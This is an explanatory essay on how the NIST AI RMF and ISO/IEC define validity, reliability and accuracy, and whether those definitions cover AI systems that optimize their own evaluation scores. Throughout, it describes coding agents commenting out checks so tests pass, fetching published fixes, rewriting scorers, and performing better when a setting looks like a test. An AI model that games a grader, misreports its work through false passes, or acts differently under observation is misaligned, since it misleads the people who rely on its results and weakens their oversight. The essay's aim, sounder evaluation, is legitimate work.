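# Validity and reliability in the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC standards when an AI system optimizes its own evaluation metric

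## What NIST and ISO mean by a valid and reliable AI system

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in 2023 by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system and treats one of them, "valid and reliable", as the base for the other six. NIST took its definitions of those words from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Developers have increasingly trained AI systems to raise scores similar to those used to judge them, and a score can rise even when the quality it is meant to measure does not improve. It is an open question whether the definitions cover that case.

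Suppose someone asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, to fix a calendar program that gives February 28 and February 29 the same weekday. An automated grader then runs unit tests, which are short programs that exercise one piece of code and report a pass or a failure. The tests fail at first because the calendar code contains a check that halts the program when two consecutive days get the same weekday. Instead of correcting the arithmetic, the agent turns the check into a comment, a line that the computer skips, and the tests pass. The grader records the task as solved, although the program still gives both days the same weekday.

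The calendar is made up, but agents have done this with real code. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a November 2025 study from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman found agents that commented out such checks to pass unit tests.

We need the exact wording of the standards' definitions to decide whether this is a validity failure in their sense and, if so, who is at fault. The fault could lie with the agent, which did not do the job, or with the people who wrote tests that an agent can pass by disabling a check. The definitions themselves may also be at fault, if their writers assumed that a system does not respond to how people measure it.

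### The base of the seven characteristics

The definitions are in the framework's third chapter, which NIST also publishes separately as *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). Besides validity and reliability, NIST asks for safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, workings and outputs that people can explain and interpret, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the bottom layer, and in the caption NIST calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness.

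NIST's reason is that deployed systems create and increase risk if they are inaccurate, unreliable or bad at handling data and settings beyond their training. Another reason, which NIST does not state, makes the layout sensible. Developers usually base claims that a system is safe, fair or secure on some test, so all of those claims weaken if test results do not mean what they seem to mean. This second reason concerns the tests, but most of NIST's section 3.1, "Valid and Reliable", concerns the system.

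### Section 3.1, phrase by phrase

NIST first defines validation, using the definition in the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, ISO's quality management vocabulary. Validation is confirmation, "through the provision of objective evidence", that a thing meets "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". A system is therefore valid only for a particular use, against requirements somebody has set and on evidence somebody has produced. In the running example, the use is software maintenance, the requirement is a repaired calendar, and the evidence is the test result.

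Under this definition, if the requirement is "repair the fault", a person who declared the agent validated because the tests passed would be wrong, since the agent did not repair it. If the requirement is "make the unit tests pass", the agent has met it in full. The only condition the definition places on the evidence is that it be objective. A passing test is objective in the ordinary sense, because anyone can run it again and get the same result. But it cannot distinguish a repair from a disabled check, and the definition does not require evidence that can.

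NIST says reliability is defined "in the same standard", but it cites a different one, ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness for information technology. Under the definition in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), an item is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure" over a set period and under given conditions. ISO and the IEC took that wording from a 2015 electrotechnical vocabulary, and the notes reflect this origin by listing stress levels, environmental conditions and maintenance among the conditions that affect reliability. NIST adds that reliability is a goal for the overall correctness of a system's operation under expected use, over its whole lifetime.

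The same ISO/IEC document also defines reliability for cybersecurity, as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". NIST left out this definition, which would have suited the coding agent's case fairly well, because the agent's results may be consistent while its behaviour is not what anyone intended.

People who study tests use "reliability" in another sense, to mean the repeatability of a score. If the agent disables the check on every run, it gets the same score every time, so the score is highly reliable in this sense. But the agent is unreliable in the AI RMF's sense, because it never performs as required.

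For accuracy NIST again follows ISO/IEC TS 5723: it is the closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". In most engineering the two halves of that phrase hardly differ. They come apart here. The true answer to "is the calendar repaired?" is no, and the accepted answer, the one the grader records, is yes. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is a device for producing accepted values where true ones would cost too much to establish, and gaming consists in getting the accepted value without the true one. (Gaming here means raising a metric by a route that does not raise the quality behind it, whatever the system's intent.)

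NIST says accuracy measures should cover error rates, such as false positives and false negatives, and how well people and AI perform together. They should also "demonstrate external validity", which it explains as "generalizable beyond the training conditions". Evaluators should always pair these measures with clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and should document their test method.

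This advice is sound and addresses part of the problem. But the error rates are presumably those of the AI system, whereas when a system passes by disabling a check, the false positive is the grader's. The tasks were also already realistic. NIST describes SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Hamin and Edelman saw the checks commented out, as a set of real past issues from open-source software libraries, and more realistic tasks would be hard to find. The scoring failed, though one could reply that a realistic test would include a colleague who reads the change before accepting it.

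Robustness, which NIST equates with generalizability, means that a system maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". ISO and the IEC adapted this definition from their AI terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, replacing "any" with "a variety of", which makes the property attainable. NIST adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

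NIST ends section 3.1 by saying that the validity and reliability of deployed systems are often assessed through ongoing testing or monitoring that confirms a system is "performing as intended". This phrase fits the running example better than any other in the section, since no maintainer intends an agent to switch off a check. But the criterion helps only if the monitoring records what the agent did, because a monitor that just counts passing tests will report that the system is performing as intended.

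In the introduction to the chapter, NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. The framework's later chapters add outcomes for its MEASURE function, which are also relevant to the choice of tests.

### A valid system and a valid score

NIST uses the word "validity" four times in section 3.1. One use is in the phrase "external validity". In the other three, validity is a property of an AI system, and one of these refers to the "measurement of validity", as if validity were a quantity in the system that could be measured. The section never defines the validity of a measurement. ISO/IEC TS 5723 does not supply a definition among the characteristics of trustworthiness it names, since validity is not one of the fifteen.

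Validation is a finding that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. Measurement validity is a property of a score and its use: the degree to which the score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. The difference matters because either can fail without the other. If an agent repairs the calendar properly but loses the point because the grader crashed, a good system has received a misleading score. If another agent tries to repair it, fails, and gets a failing grade, the score is a good measurement of a bad system. In the running example both validation and measurement validity fail, so people can describe it very differently without disagreeing about any fact.

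NIST staff use the second notion when they write about tests. Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between a task's purpose and its implementation in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". NIST's *Background*, a companion page to their study, states that the evaluator's intent determines whether a solution counts as cheating, regardless of what the model understood or meant. The section of the framework that explains what "valid" means does not include this notion.

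NIST does warn, in an earlier chapter on the difficulties of measuring risk, that measurement approaches can be oversimplified or "gamed", and that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real settings. The warning about gaming is one item in a list of pitfalls with metrics for risk and harm. NIST does not define gaming there, and section 3.1 does not discuss it.

Specialists divide measurement validity into narrower kinds, two of which are useful for the coding agent. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. This quality is called the construct, and here it is skill at repairing software faults. A result has external validity if it holds under conditions of use as well as under test conditions.

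Suppose the agent attempts 100 faults and passes the tests on 70. A software company reads the score and expects the agent to repair about seven faults in ten. But suppose 20 of the 70 passes came from disabled checks. The agent repaired only 50 faults, and the other 20 points measure, roughly, a knack for making tests pass, so construct validity has partly failed. In a different case, all 70 repairs are real, but every test fault came from small, tidy programs, and the agent repairs only 30 faults in 100 in the company's sprawling old code. Construct validity held because the test measured repair skill correctly, but external validity failed because the result did not generalize to the company's code.

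According to NIST's *Background* page, unintended solutions can mean that an evaluation does not measure what its makers think, which damages external validity. That is usually right, with one exception. If the agent disables checks at the company just as it did in the test, its pass rate there may well be 70 percent again. The test result would then match the pass rate at the company, even though 20 of every 100 faults were marked as passing and still in the code. A company that compared only pass rates before and after deployment would not notice the problem. The request for external validity in section 3.1 therefore cannot replace a request for construct validity. NIST's explanation of external validity narrows the request further, because it refers to conditions beyond training, while evaluators also worry about conditions beyond the test.

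### Test defects and failures that the system produces

Scores can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to optimization. A person writing unit tests for the calendar program may misread the specification and expect Monday for a date that falls on a Tuesday. Every agent that repairs the program correctly then fails that test. This is a test defect, a flaw that people put into a test and that distorts scores even if the system does not exploit it.

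The disabled check is a different case. Until an agent disables the check, the tests may rank agents correctly, because every agent that passes has made the repair. The score loses its meaning when a system acts on it or has already been shaped by it, which can be called a system-produced validity failure. A rough way to distinguish this from a defect in the test is to imagine a system that simply attempts the repair, whatever the tests look like. If that system's score would still be misleading, the test is defective.

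The line between these two kinds of failure is not always clear. Suppose the tests try only one date, February 29, 2024. A half-finished repair that happens to get this date right will pass, so the test is defective. The same weakness lets an agent pass by writing a special rule for that date and leaving the rest of the calendar broken. Hamin and Edelman found similar tricks on coding benchmarks. In the original example, too, people wrote tests that code with a disabled check could pass. Reasonable evaluators differ on whether such a gap is already a defect before anyone exploits it, and the answer matters because it determines who has something to correct.

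### Three ways to optimize a metric

"The system optimized its own metric" can describe three rather different histories.

An AI system can come to optimize its own evaluation metric when developers train it on that metric. Reinforcement learning, for example, strengthens whatever behaviour gets a higher reward. If the reward depends on passing a test, the model gets as much for disabling a check as for fixing the problem. NIST explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully, or a model may settle on unintended solutions that score well, a problem known as reward hacking. The model can then do the same on tests it has never seen.

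In another case, the system acts on the metric during the test. An agent can discover a loophole with its tools even if it has never encountered the grader before. NIST points out that the ability to run code gives an agent a highly flexible way to interact with its environment, and so many new ways to solve a task that nobody intended. CAISI calls the disabled check an instance of grader gaming because it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. Some agents found newer versions of the code online that already contained the fix. CAISI calls this solution contamination because the agents accessed information that improperly reveals the answer.

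In the remaining history, the system was chosen or modified according to its score on the metric. For example, a developer builds twenty versions of an agent and releases the one with the highest score. If one version happens to disable checks, this process favours it, even though nobody trained it to do so on this test. A system that rewrites its own instructions or code and keeps each change that raises the score goes through the same selection without human involvement.

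Evidence that an AI system has optimized its own evaluation metric can come from training, from its actions during a test, or from selection among versions. Evidence from training is in the record of rewards, evidence from actions during a test is in the transcript of the run, and evidence from selection is in the history of discarded versions, which an outside evaluator seldom sees. An evaluator who reads only the winning version's transcript may find a disabled check and still not learn how that version came to be selected. Section 3.1 of the NIST AI RMF does not distinguish among these cases.

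### The present status of the text

NIST released the AI RMF on January 26, 2023, and calls it a living document. It planned to review the framework with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. A minor revision would be numbered version 1.1, and a major one would change the first number. NIST says on the framework's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that version 1.0 "is being revised".

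The known instruction behind the revision comes from the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025. In a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST reports that the plan tasked it with removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Section 3.1 refers to none of these, so NIST could fully carry out the instruction without changing any definition in the section, though it remains free to change more.

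No revised text had appeared by early December 2026, so the January 2023 wording still stands. The next version may have a different name, because an executive order now directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, as ExecutiveGov reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses the new term as its title, but its September 30, 2026 edition still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under the old name.

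ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST also released a separate draft, NIST AI 200-2, which gives organizations a method for building their own AI assessments, and took comments on it until October 6, 2026. The draft does not change section 3.1 of the AI RMF.

The ISO texts that NIST cites have changed more than the framework has. BSI, the British standards body, lists ISO/IEC TS 5723 as current but under review. In May, ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced ISO 9000:2015, the source of NIST's definition of validation. ISO reports new terms and modified definitions in the foreword but doesn't list which definitions it modified. NIST cites the 2015 edition by its year, so the replacement does not by itself alter section 3.1. When NIST publishes its revision, it will have to decide whether to keep the 2015 definition or adopt whatever the new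 edition contains.

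## How optimizing a score separates it from the quality it stands for

Whichever definition of validation NIST adopts, it will apply to scores that developers and their systems have optimized. People usually describe what happens to such scores with Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The adage, which goes back to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, doesn't specify how far a score will drift from the quality it stands for, or whether anyone would notice. A simple statistical model partly answers both questions.

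### A score as quality plus error

Write the metric as M = U + E. Here U is the quality that the evaluator wants to measure (the construct), and E is the error, meaning everything else that moves the score. Suppose a developer has a large pool of candidate agents. Across the pool, U and E are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero. The candidates with a score of m then have an average quality of

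E[U | M = m] = m · var(U) / (var(U) + var(E)),

where E before a square bracket means an average and "var" means variance, a measure of spread.

Call the fraction b. Then U − bM is the part of quality that the score does not explain. Its covariance with M is var(U) − b(var(U) + var(E)), which is zero because of how we chose b. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so U − bM averages zero whatever the score is, and U therefore averages bm when M = m. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) state the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and interpret it to mean that optimization effort divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

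Suppose both variances are 1, and the developer tests 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The metric then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages about 3.24 × 1.414 = 4.58. On average, that score is half quality and half error, about 2.29 each.

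The winner's score of 4.58 is twice its actual quality, even though no candidate in this pool manipulated the test. The developer picked the highest total, and a high total tends to include a lucky error. Selecting by score was still worthwhile, because a candidate picked at random would have an average quality of 0. The truly best candidate would average 3.24, and the winner has about 71 percent of that.

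Searching more candidates widens the gap between score and quality. With only 10 candidates, the winning score averages about 2.18, of which 1.09 is error. An evaluator who knows the variances of both quality and error can correct for this by halving the score, but in practice evaluators rarely know the variance of the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect with a team that drafts basketball players on height alone, and describes it as the form of Goodhart's law that seems easiest to beat.

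The score also ranks candidates less reliably near the top. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over the whole pool, but only about 0.25 among candidates that score above 4.58. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that for normal variables this correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises. They call the result "benign" when average quality still keeps growing, but even then the score is little help in choosing between the first and third places on a leaderboard.

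### Errors that a retest finds and errors that it repeats

Suppose the developer tests the winner again, on new tasks of the same kind and under the same scoring rule.

If the error arose by chance, for example because the original tasks happened to suit the winner, the error on new tasks averages zero. The expected score then falls from 4.58 to 2.29, which reveals the original error.

But suppose the error was a stable exploit, such as a habit of disabling the check that makes a test fail. The agent would do the same on the new tasks, and every retest would give 4.58 again. The score would be reliable in the measurement sense, because it repeats, but half of it would still have nothing to do with quality.

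The first round of scores can't distinguish these cases, because the pool, the winner and the formula can be the same in all of them. A steady score is evidence that the result was not luck, but people easily mistake it for evidence of validity.

Real errors are probably mixtures of luck and stable exploits. If each accounts for half of the error variance, the retest score is about 3.44. An evaluator who sees the score drop by 1.15 may conclude that she has found all of the error and that the rest is quality, when she has removed only half of the error.

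Rerunning the same tasks captures only the random variation within a run, such as the agent's random choices between possible actions. Running new tasks also captures the variation due to which tasks were selected.

### When quality falls while the score rises

In the example above, quality always rises with the score, only more slowly. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found a worse result when they studied reward models, which are language models that developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use the prediction as a reward when they train another model.

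The researchers needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from humans, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its score, which they called the gold score, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With more optimization, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score was still rising.

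Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. The gold score follows d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α sets the early gain and β the later decline. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. They chose the best-of-n form from data with n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to 60,000, which is a better test than fitting a curve afterwards. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline.

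The fall shows that the normal model leaves something out. To say what, Gao and colleagues turned to four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished, and which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also summarizes:

- Regressional: the metric contains error, and selection picks up the error along with the quality, as in the worked example.
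- Extremal: the link between metric and quality holds in the ordinary range and breaks at the extremes. Longer answers may be better up to a point, for instance, and worse beyond it.
- Causal: the metric and the quality go together, but raising the metric does not raise the quality. Informative answers tend to be long, yet padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: an agent actively manipulates the metric.

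Gao and colleagues attribute the early shortfall to the regressional variant and expect the extremal one to explain most of the decline. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial behaviour and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of it. Coding agents that comment out checks arguably are capable of it, so the 2022 curves should not be used as a forecast for today's agents. The gold score was also a model's output, so the experiment could not measure how far that score differed from what people wanted.

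A rare, large error is enough to make quality rise and then fall. Suppose the metric equals quality exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 has an exploit worth 10 points. With 10 candidates, the winner's quality averages about 1.5, and with 100 it averages 2.3. With 1,000 candidates, at least one of them has the exploit 63 percent of the time and then wins, so the winner's average quality drops to about 1.4. (With many more candidates it creeps up again, because selection continues among those with the exploit.)

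In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result about heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected candidates falls back to the average of the whole pool as the selection threshold rises, because a huge score almost always comes from a huge error, which carries no information about quality. If an independent error has a light enough tail, average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that the effect depends on the error's tail. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect, while power-law errors with a thicker tail than the quality's make score and quality negatively correlated among the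 top scores.

Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalizing a model for moving far from the original. Kwa and colleagues show that this does not work when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, because the model can raise its average reward without limit by giving extremely overrated answers so rarely that the penalty stays near zero. But the open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, and a bounded metric cannot be heavy-tailed. A pass rate on unit tests lies between 0 and 100 percent, so the theorem does not directly describe the coding agent.

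The assumption that error and quality are independent is the more doubtful one. An agent that disables a check usually does so instead of repairing the fault, so high error and low quality occur together. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze the case where the two are related. If c is the covariance of quality U and error E, the fraction in the formula becomes (var(U) + c) / (var(U) + var(E) + 2c). They require quality to vary more than error, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that condition, it can be negative. For example, with a quality variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of score goes with a quarter of a point less quality, even without a heavy tail.

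They also construct a case in which errors are heavy-tailed and large errors coincide with low quality. Average quality then falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. To predict the damage, an evaluator therefore has to know how the error is related to quality as well as how heavy its tail is.

Other studies have mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the effect across a wide range of training environments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that improvement followed by decline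 is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the effect of the amount of training data. The newest work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), studies this effect using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2 percent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, too small a difference to favor either with confidence. Growth in proportion to the data explained only 57 percent. Growth is slow under either logarithmic form. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues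 advise developers to let the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data and no faster. Their gold standard is again a model, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

### Overfitting to a reused test set

An AI system can get a misleading score in at least four ways, one of which requires no misbehaviour by the system. In this case, a developer scores a version on a test set, uses the result to decide what to change, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. Although nobody trains the system on the test items, each decision depends a little on their peculiarities, and this dependence accumulates.

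Statisticians call such questions about the data adaptive because each one depends on earlier answers. If a developer fixes a classifier before anyone looks at the n test items, the probability that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by τ or more is at most 2e^(−2τ²n). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this bound in its analysis. With 10,000 test items, the developer can be 95 percent sure that the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. If she tests 1,000 classifiers, all fixed in advance, she can add up their failure probabilities to get a margin of about 2.3 points that holds for all of them at once with the same confidence, less than one point wider than the margin for a single classifier.

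The bound does not cover a classifier that she designed after seeing results on the same items. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that for m questions fixed in advance, the test set has to grow only with log m. When each question can depend on earlier answers and the evaluator answers with plain averages, the requirement can grow in proportion to m. The safe method is to use a fresh test set for each question, which for 1,000 classifiers at the precision above would take 10 million items instead of 10,000.

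An experiment in the 2015 paper shows how large the error can get. Dwork and colleagues generated data with 10,000 attributes of noise and gave each item a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. An imaginary analyst had 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items. She kept only attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. She then classified items by a vote of the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations. This classifier appeared to be more than 63 percent accurate on the test set.

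If she had fixed 10,001 classifiers in advance, roughly one for each question she asked, the bound would have put every error below 2.5 points with 95 percent confidence. The actual error was over 13 points. Each correlation was tiny and due to chance, but she had chosen attributes whose correlations all raised her score on the test items, so 500 small advantages added up to a large one. On fresh data, the score was about 50 percent.

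The same thing happens outside simulations. In Kaggle's data-analysis competitions, participants repeatedly submit models to a public leaderboard, and the organizers then score the final entries on an unused test set. Dwork and colleagues report that comparing the two scores often reveals significant overfitting. A system that rewrites its own code to raise its score goes through the same loop, possibly much faster than a human competitor.

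The 2015 paper's "reusable holdout" is a partial remedy that places an algorithm between the developer and the test set. If the training and test results agree, the algorithm only confirms this; otherwise, it gives an answer with random noise added. The developer learns little about individual test items, which limits overfitting. In the experiment, this method reported the useless classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points. The protection ends after a certain number of overfitted attempts, and it does not correct a faulty scoring rule.

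### Exploiting the scoring rule

A system may find, by accident or by searching, an output that scores well but lacks the intended quality. If the score then guides training or selection, such outputs become more common. The disabled check is an example of this process.

In a hypothetical case, an agent attempts a real repair 95 times in 100 and succeeds in 40 percent of those attempts. The other 5 times, it disables a check and always passes. It therefore passes 43 times in 100 but repairs only 38 faults. The developer then trains the next version to imitate only the attempts that passed. The agent disabled a check in nearly 12 percent of those, compared with 5 percent of all attempts.

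If the agent gets no better at repairing, after five such rounds it disables the check in 84 percent of attempts. Its pass rate rises from 43 to 90 percent, while the share of faults it repairs falls from 38 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. Real training would presumably also improve the repairs, which would slow this down. But the metric here is bounded and the arithmetic is simple, so quality can collapse while the score rises, even without the unusual conditions in the theorems.

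New tasks would not help the developer, because disabling the check works on those too. She would have to compare the score with something the exploit does not affect, such as a programmer's reading of the changed code. She could also have prevented this exploit before testing by having the grader restore any check the agent removed. Such fixes work for exploits somebody has thought of, but it is much harder to show that none remain.

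### Reaching the answer or the scorer

Sometimes the system bypasses the task. It may find the answer, which CAISI calls solution contamination, or edit the program that computes its score. NIST reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, saw AI models do both during tests. In terms of the model, if an agent rewrites the scorer to report full marks, the resulting metric contains no U.

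Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested how far a designer can prevent this in *RewardHackingAgents*. They gave agents machine-learning tasks in a workspace that held both the test data and the scoring code, and used scripted attacks that either tampered with the scoring or trained on the test data. With no protection, both attacks succeeded every time. Computing the score outside the workspace from an untouched copy of the code stopped the tampering, but training on the test data still succeeded every time. Blocking access to the test data during training stopped that attack but not the tampering. Only the two measures together stopped both.

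Atinafu and Cohen found that full protection added about 2 percent to the running time when the agent changed nothing. When agents did edit code, locking the scorer added roughly 25 to 31 percent. This overhead is small enough that designers have little excuse for leaving both weaknesses unprotected. But the attacks were scripts aimed at these two known weaknesses, and the study excluded escapes through the operating system, so it shows only that designers can fix the weaknesses they know about.

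Testing an agent on new tasks distinguishes the two kinds of cheating. An agent that found the answers to particular tasks should score lower on new tasks whose answers it cannot reach, but if it rewrites the scorer, new tasks make no difference to its score.

### Behaving differently when a test is recognizable

A test usually differs from ordinary use in ways unrelated to the task, such as a familiar instruction format or unusually tidy files. If a system's behaviour comes to depend on these signs, it may do careful work when they are present and worse work when they are absent. Training that rewarded careful work mainly in test-like settings could produce this dependence even if the system has no intention to deceive.

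Suppose a coding agent properly repairs 70 of 100 faults under test but 45 of 100 at a company, solely because the test looks like a test. This is a failure of external validity, even though the agent tampered with nothing. If U is the quality the company will get, U is 45 and the other 25 points of the test score are error.

Another hundred tasks in the same format would give about 70 again, however well they represented the company's programming problems. To expose the difference, the new tasks would also have to look like the company's ordinary work, including details that test designers may not think of as part of the task. Designers can remove the signs of a test that they know about, but they cannot easily prove that the system has no others to use. Evaluators can also compare test results with records of what the system did in use.

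### What fresh data, repetition and design can do

In this table, fresh data means new tasks that represent the intended use, with the same scoring rule and the same access. Repetition means running the same tasks again.

| Route | Does fresh representative data expose it? | Does repetition expose it? | Could a designer have closed it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to a reused test set | Yes, the score falls | No, the same items favour the system again | Largely, with an unused final test set or restricted feedback |
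| Exploiting the scoring rule | No, if the exploit works on the new tasks | No, unless the exploit works only on some runs | In part, for exploits that someone foresees |
| Reaching the answer | Yes, if the new answers are out of reach | No, if the answer is still within reach | Largely, by blocking known ways to reach it |
| Altering the scorer | No | No, if the scorer is still open to changes | Largely, by scoring outside the system's workspace |
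| Behaving differently when a test is recognizable | Only if the new test also looks like ordinary use | No, the same signs are present | In part, by removing the signs that designers know about |

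## The view that the existing definitions already cover the failure

New tasks and repeated runs often fail to expose an exploited scoring rule, which is a weakness in the tests but not necessarily in the definitions. On one view, NIST's definition of validation already excludes a gamed score, so assessors only have to find out which scores are gamed. The argument given here for this view is reconstructed from several NIST documents.

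### A definition with no condition on cause

Validation requires confirmation that a system serves its intended use. If a company asks an agent to repair its calendar program and the agent disables the check, the test results do not provide that confirmation, because the tests would have passed without a repair. The company has therefore not validated the agent for this use. The conclusion would be the same whether the pass was misleading because a tester had typed the wrong weekday into the expected results or because training had rewarded the agent for disabling checks.

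The definition requires only that the evidence be objective, and a passing test is objective. A defender of this view can answer that the evidence must also confirm something, and that a passing test confirms a repair only to the extent that the test would be less likely to pass without the repair.

If the agent passes the tests on 70 of 100 faults but repairs only 50, and every repaired fault passes, then 20 of the 50 unrepaired faults also pass. A repaired fault therefore passes with probability 1 and an unrepaired one with probability 0.4, so a pass multiplies the odds of a repair by 1/0.4 = 2.5. The odds were even before the test, so a pass raises them to 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71 percent. If the agent never disabled a check, a pass would make a repair certain. If it disabled one whenever it failed to repair a fault, all 100 faults would pass and the multiplier would be 1, so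 a pass would carry no information about whether the agent had repaired the fault.

A gamed score can therefore still be some evidence. Gaming weakens the evidence by degrees, and the company has to decide how much evidence is enough for its intended use. But the company can calculate the 2.5 only if it already knows that 20 of the passes are false.

Under this reading, an assessor can reject a score without knowing what caused the failure. This is practical because an outside assessor seldom sees the discarded versions of an agent or the rewards from its training. The definition also applies to exploits that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a list of forbidden causes would have to be updated for each new one.

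### CAISI's definition of cheating

Hamin and Edelman of CAISI offer the closest support for this view from NIST staff. They define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between a task's purpose and its implementation, and they are concerned that cheating makes a measurement less useful for decisions about real-world adoption. Validation for an intended use is supposed to inform the same decisions.

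In its background page to the study, NIST defines cheating more broadly than violating explicit rules in the task prompt. Only the evaluator's intent matters for measurement validity, so an agent that stumbles on a loophole undermines the score as much as one that has learned to look for loopholes. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of an instruction as a separate but important issue.

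NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions. Suppose one agent repairs 55 of 100 faults and never disables a check, while its competitor repairs 50 and gets 20 more passes by disabling checks. The competitor scores higher, 70 to 55. A company that buys the higher-scoring agent gets fewer repairs, regardless of why that agent disabled checks.

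CAISI's definition supports only part of the view, however. It requires the model to exploit something, whether or not it intends to, but a tester's mistake about the weekday can ruin a score without any cheating. The definition also concerns a measurement, whereas ISO's definition of validation concerns the thing being validated. To connect the two, a defender of the view must also assume that a score can't confirm that a requirement about repairs has been met if it doesn't measure repair skill. This assumption is plausible, and NIST comes close to stating it in its guidance on the MEASURE function.

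### The MEASURE outcomes applied to the coding agent

The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions, GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE, and NIST lists outcomes that an organization should reach under each. Suppose the company plans to deploy the agent with the 70 passes, unaware that 20 of them came from disabled checks. The table applies seven MEASURE outcomes to this agent. "Passes until someone looks" means the company could, in good faith, record the outcome as achieved until a person examined the agent's work. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

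| Outcome | What NIST asks for | Result for the gamed agent |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 1.2 | Organizations regularly assess and update the "appropriateness of AI metrics" and the effectiveness of their controls | Passes until someone looks at whether a pass means a repair |
| MEASURE 1.3 | Assessments involve "independent assessors", internal experts who were not the system's "front-line developers", or both | Passes, since the outcome concerns who takes part |
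| MEASURE 2.3 | Performance is "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" | Passes, if the company also accepts repairs on the basis of unit tests |
| MEASURE 2.4 | The system's "functionality and behavior" are "monitored when in production" | Passes until someone looks at the code the agent changed |
| MEASURE 2.5 | Before deployment, the system is "demonstrated to be valid and reliable" | Fails, even if nobody has noticed |
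| MEASURE 2.13 | "Effectiveness of the employed TEVV metrics and processes" is "evaluated and documented" | Passes until someone looks at how many passes are real repairs |
| MEASURE 4.2 | Experts help to "validate whether the system is performing consistently as intended" | Passes until a programmer looks at the changes, then fails |

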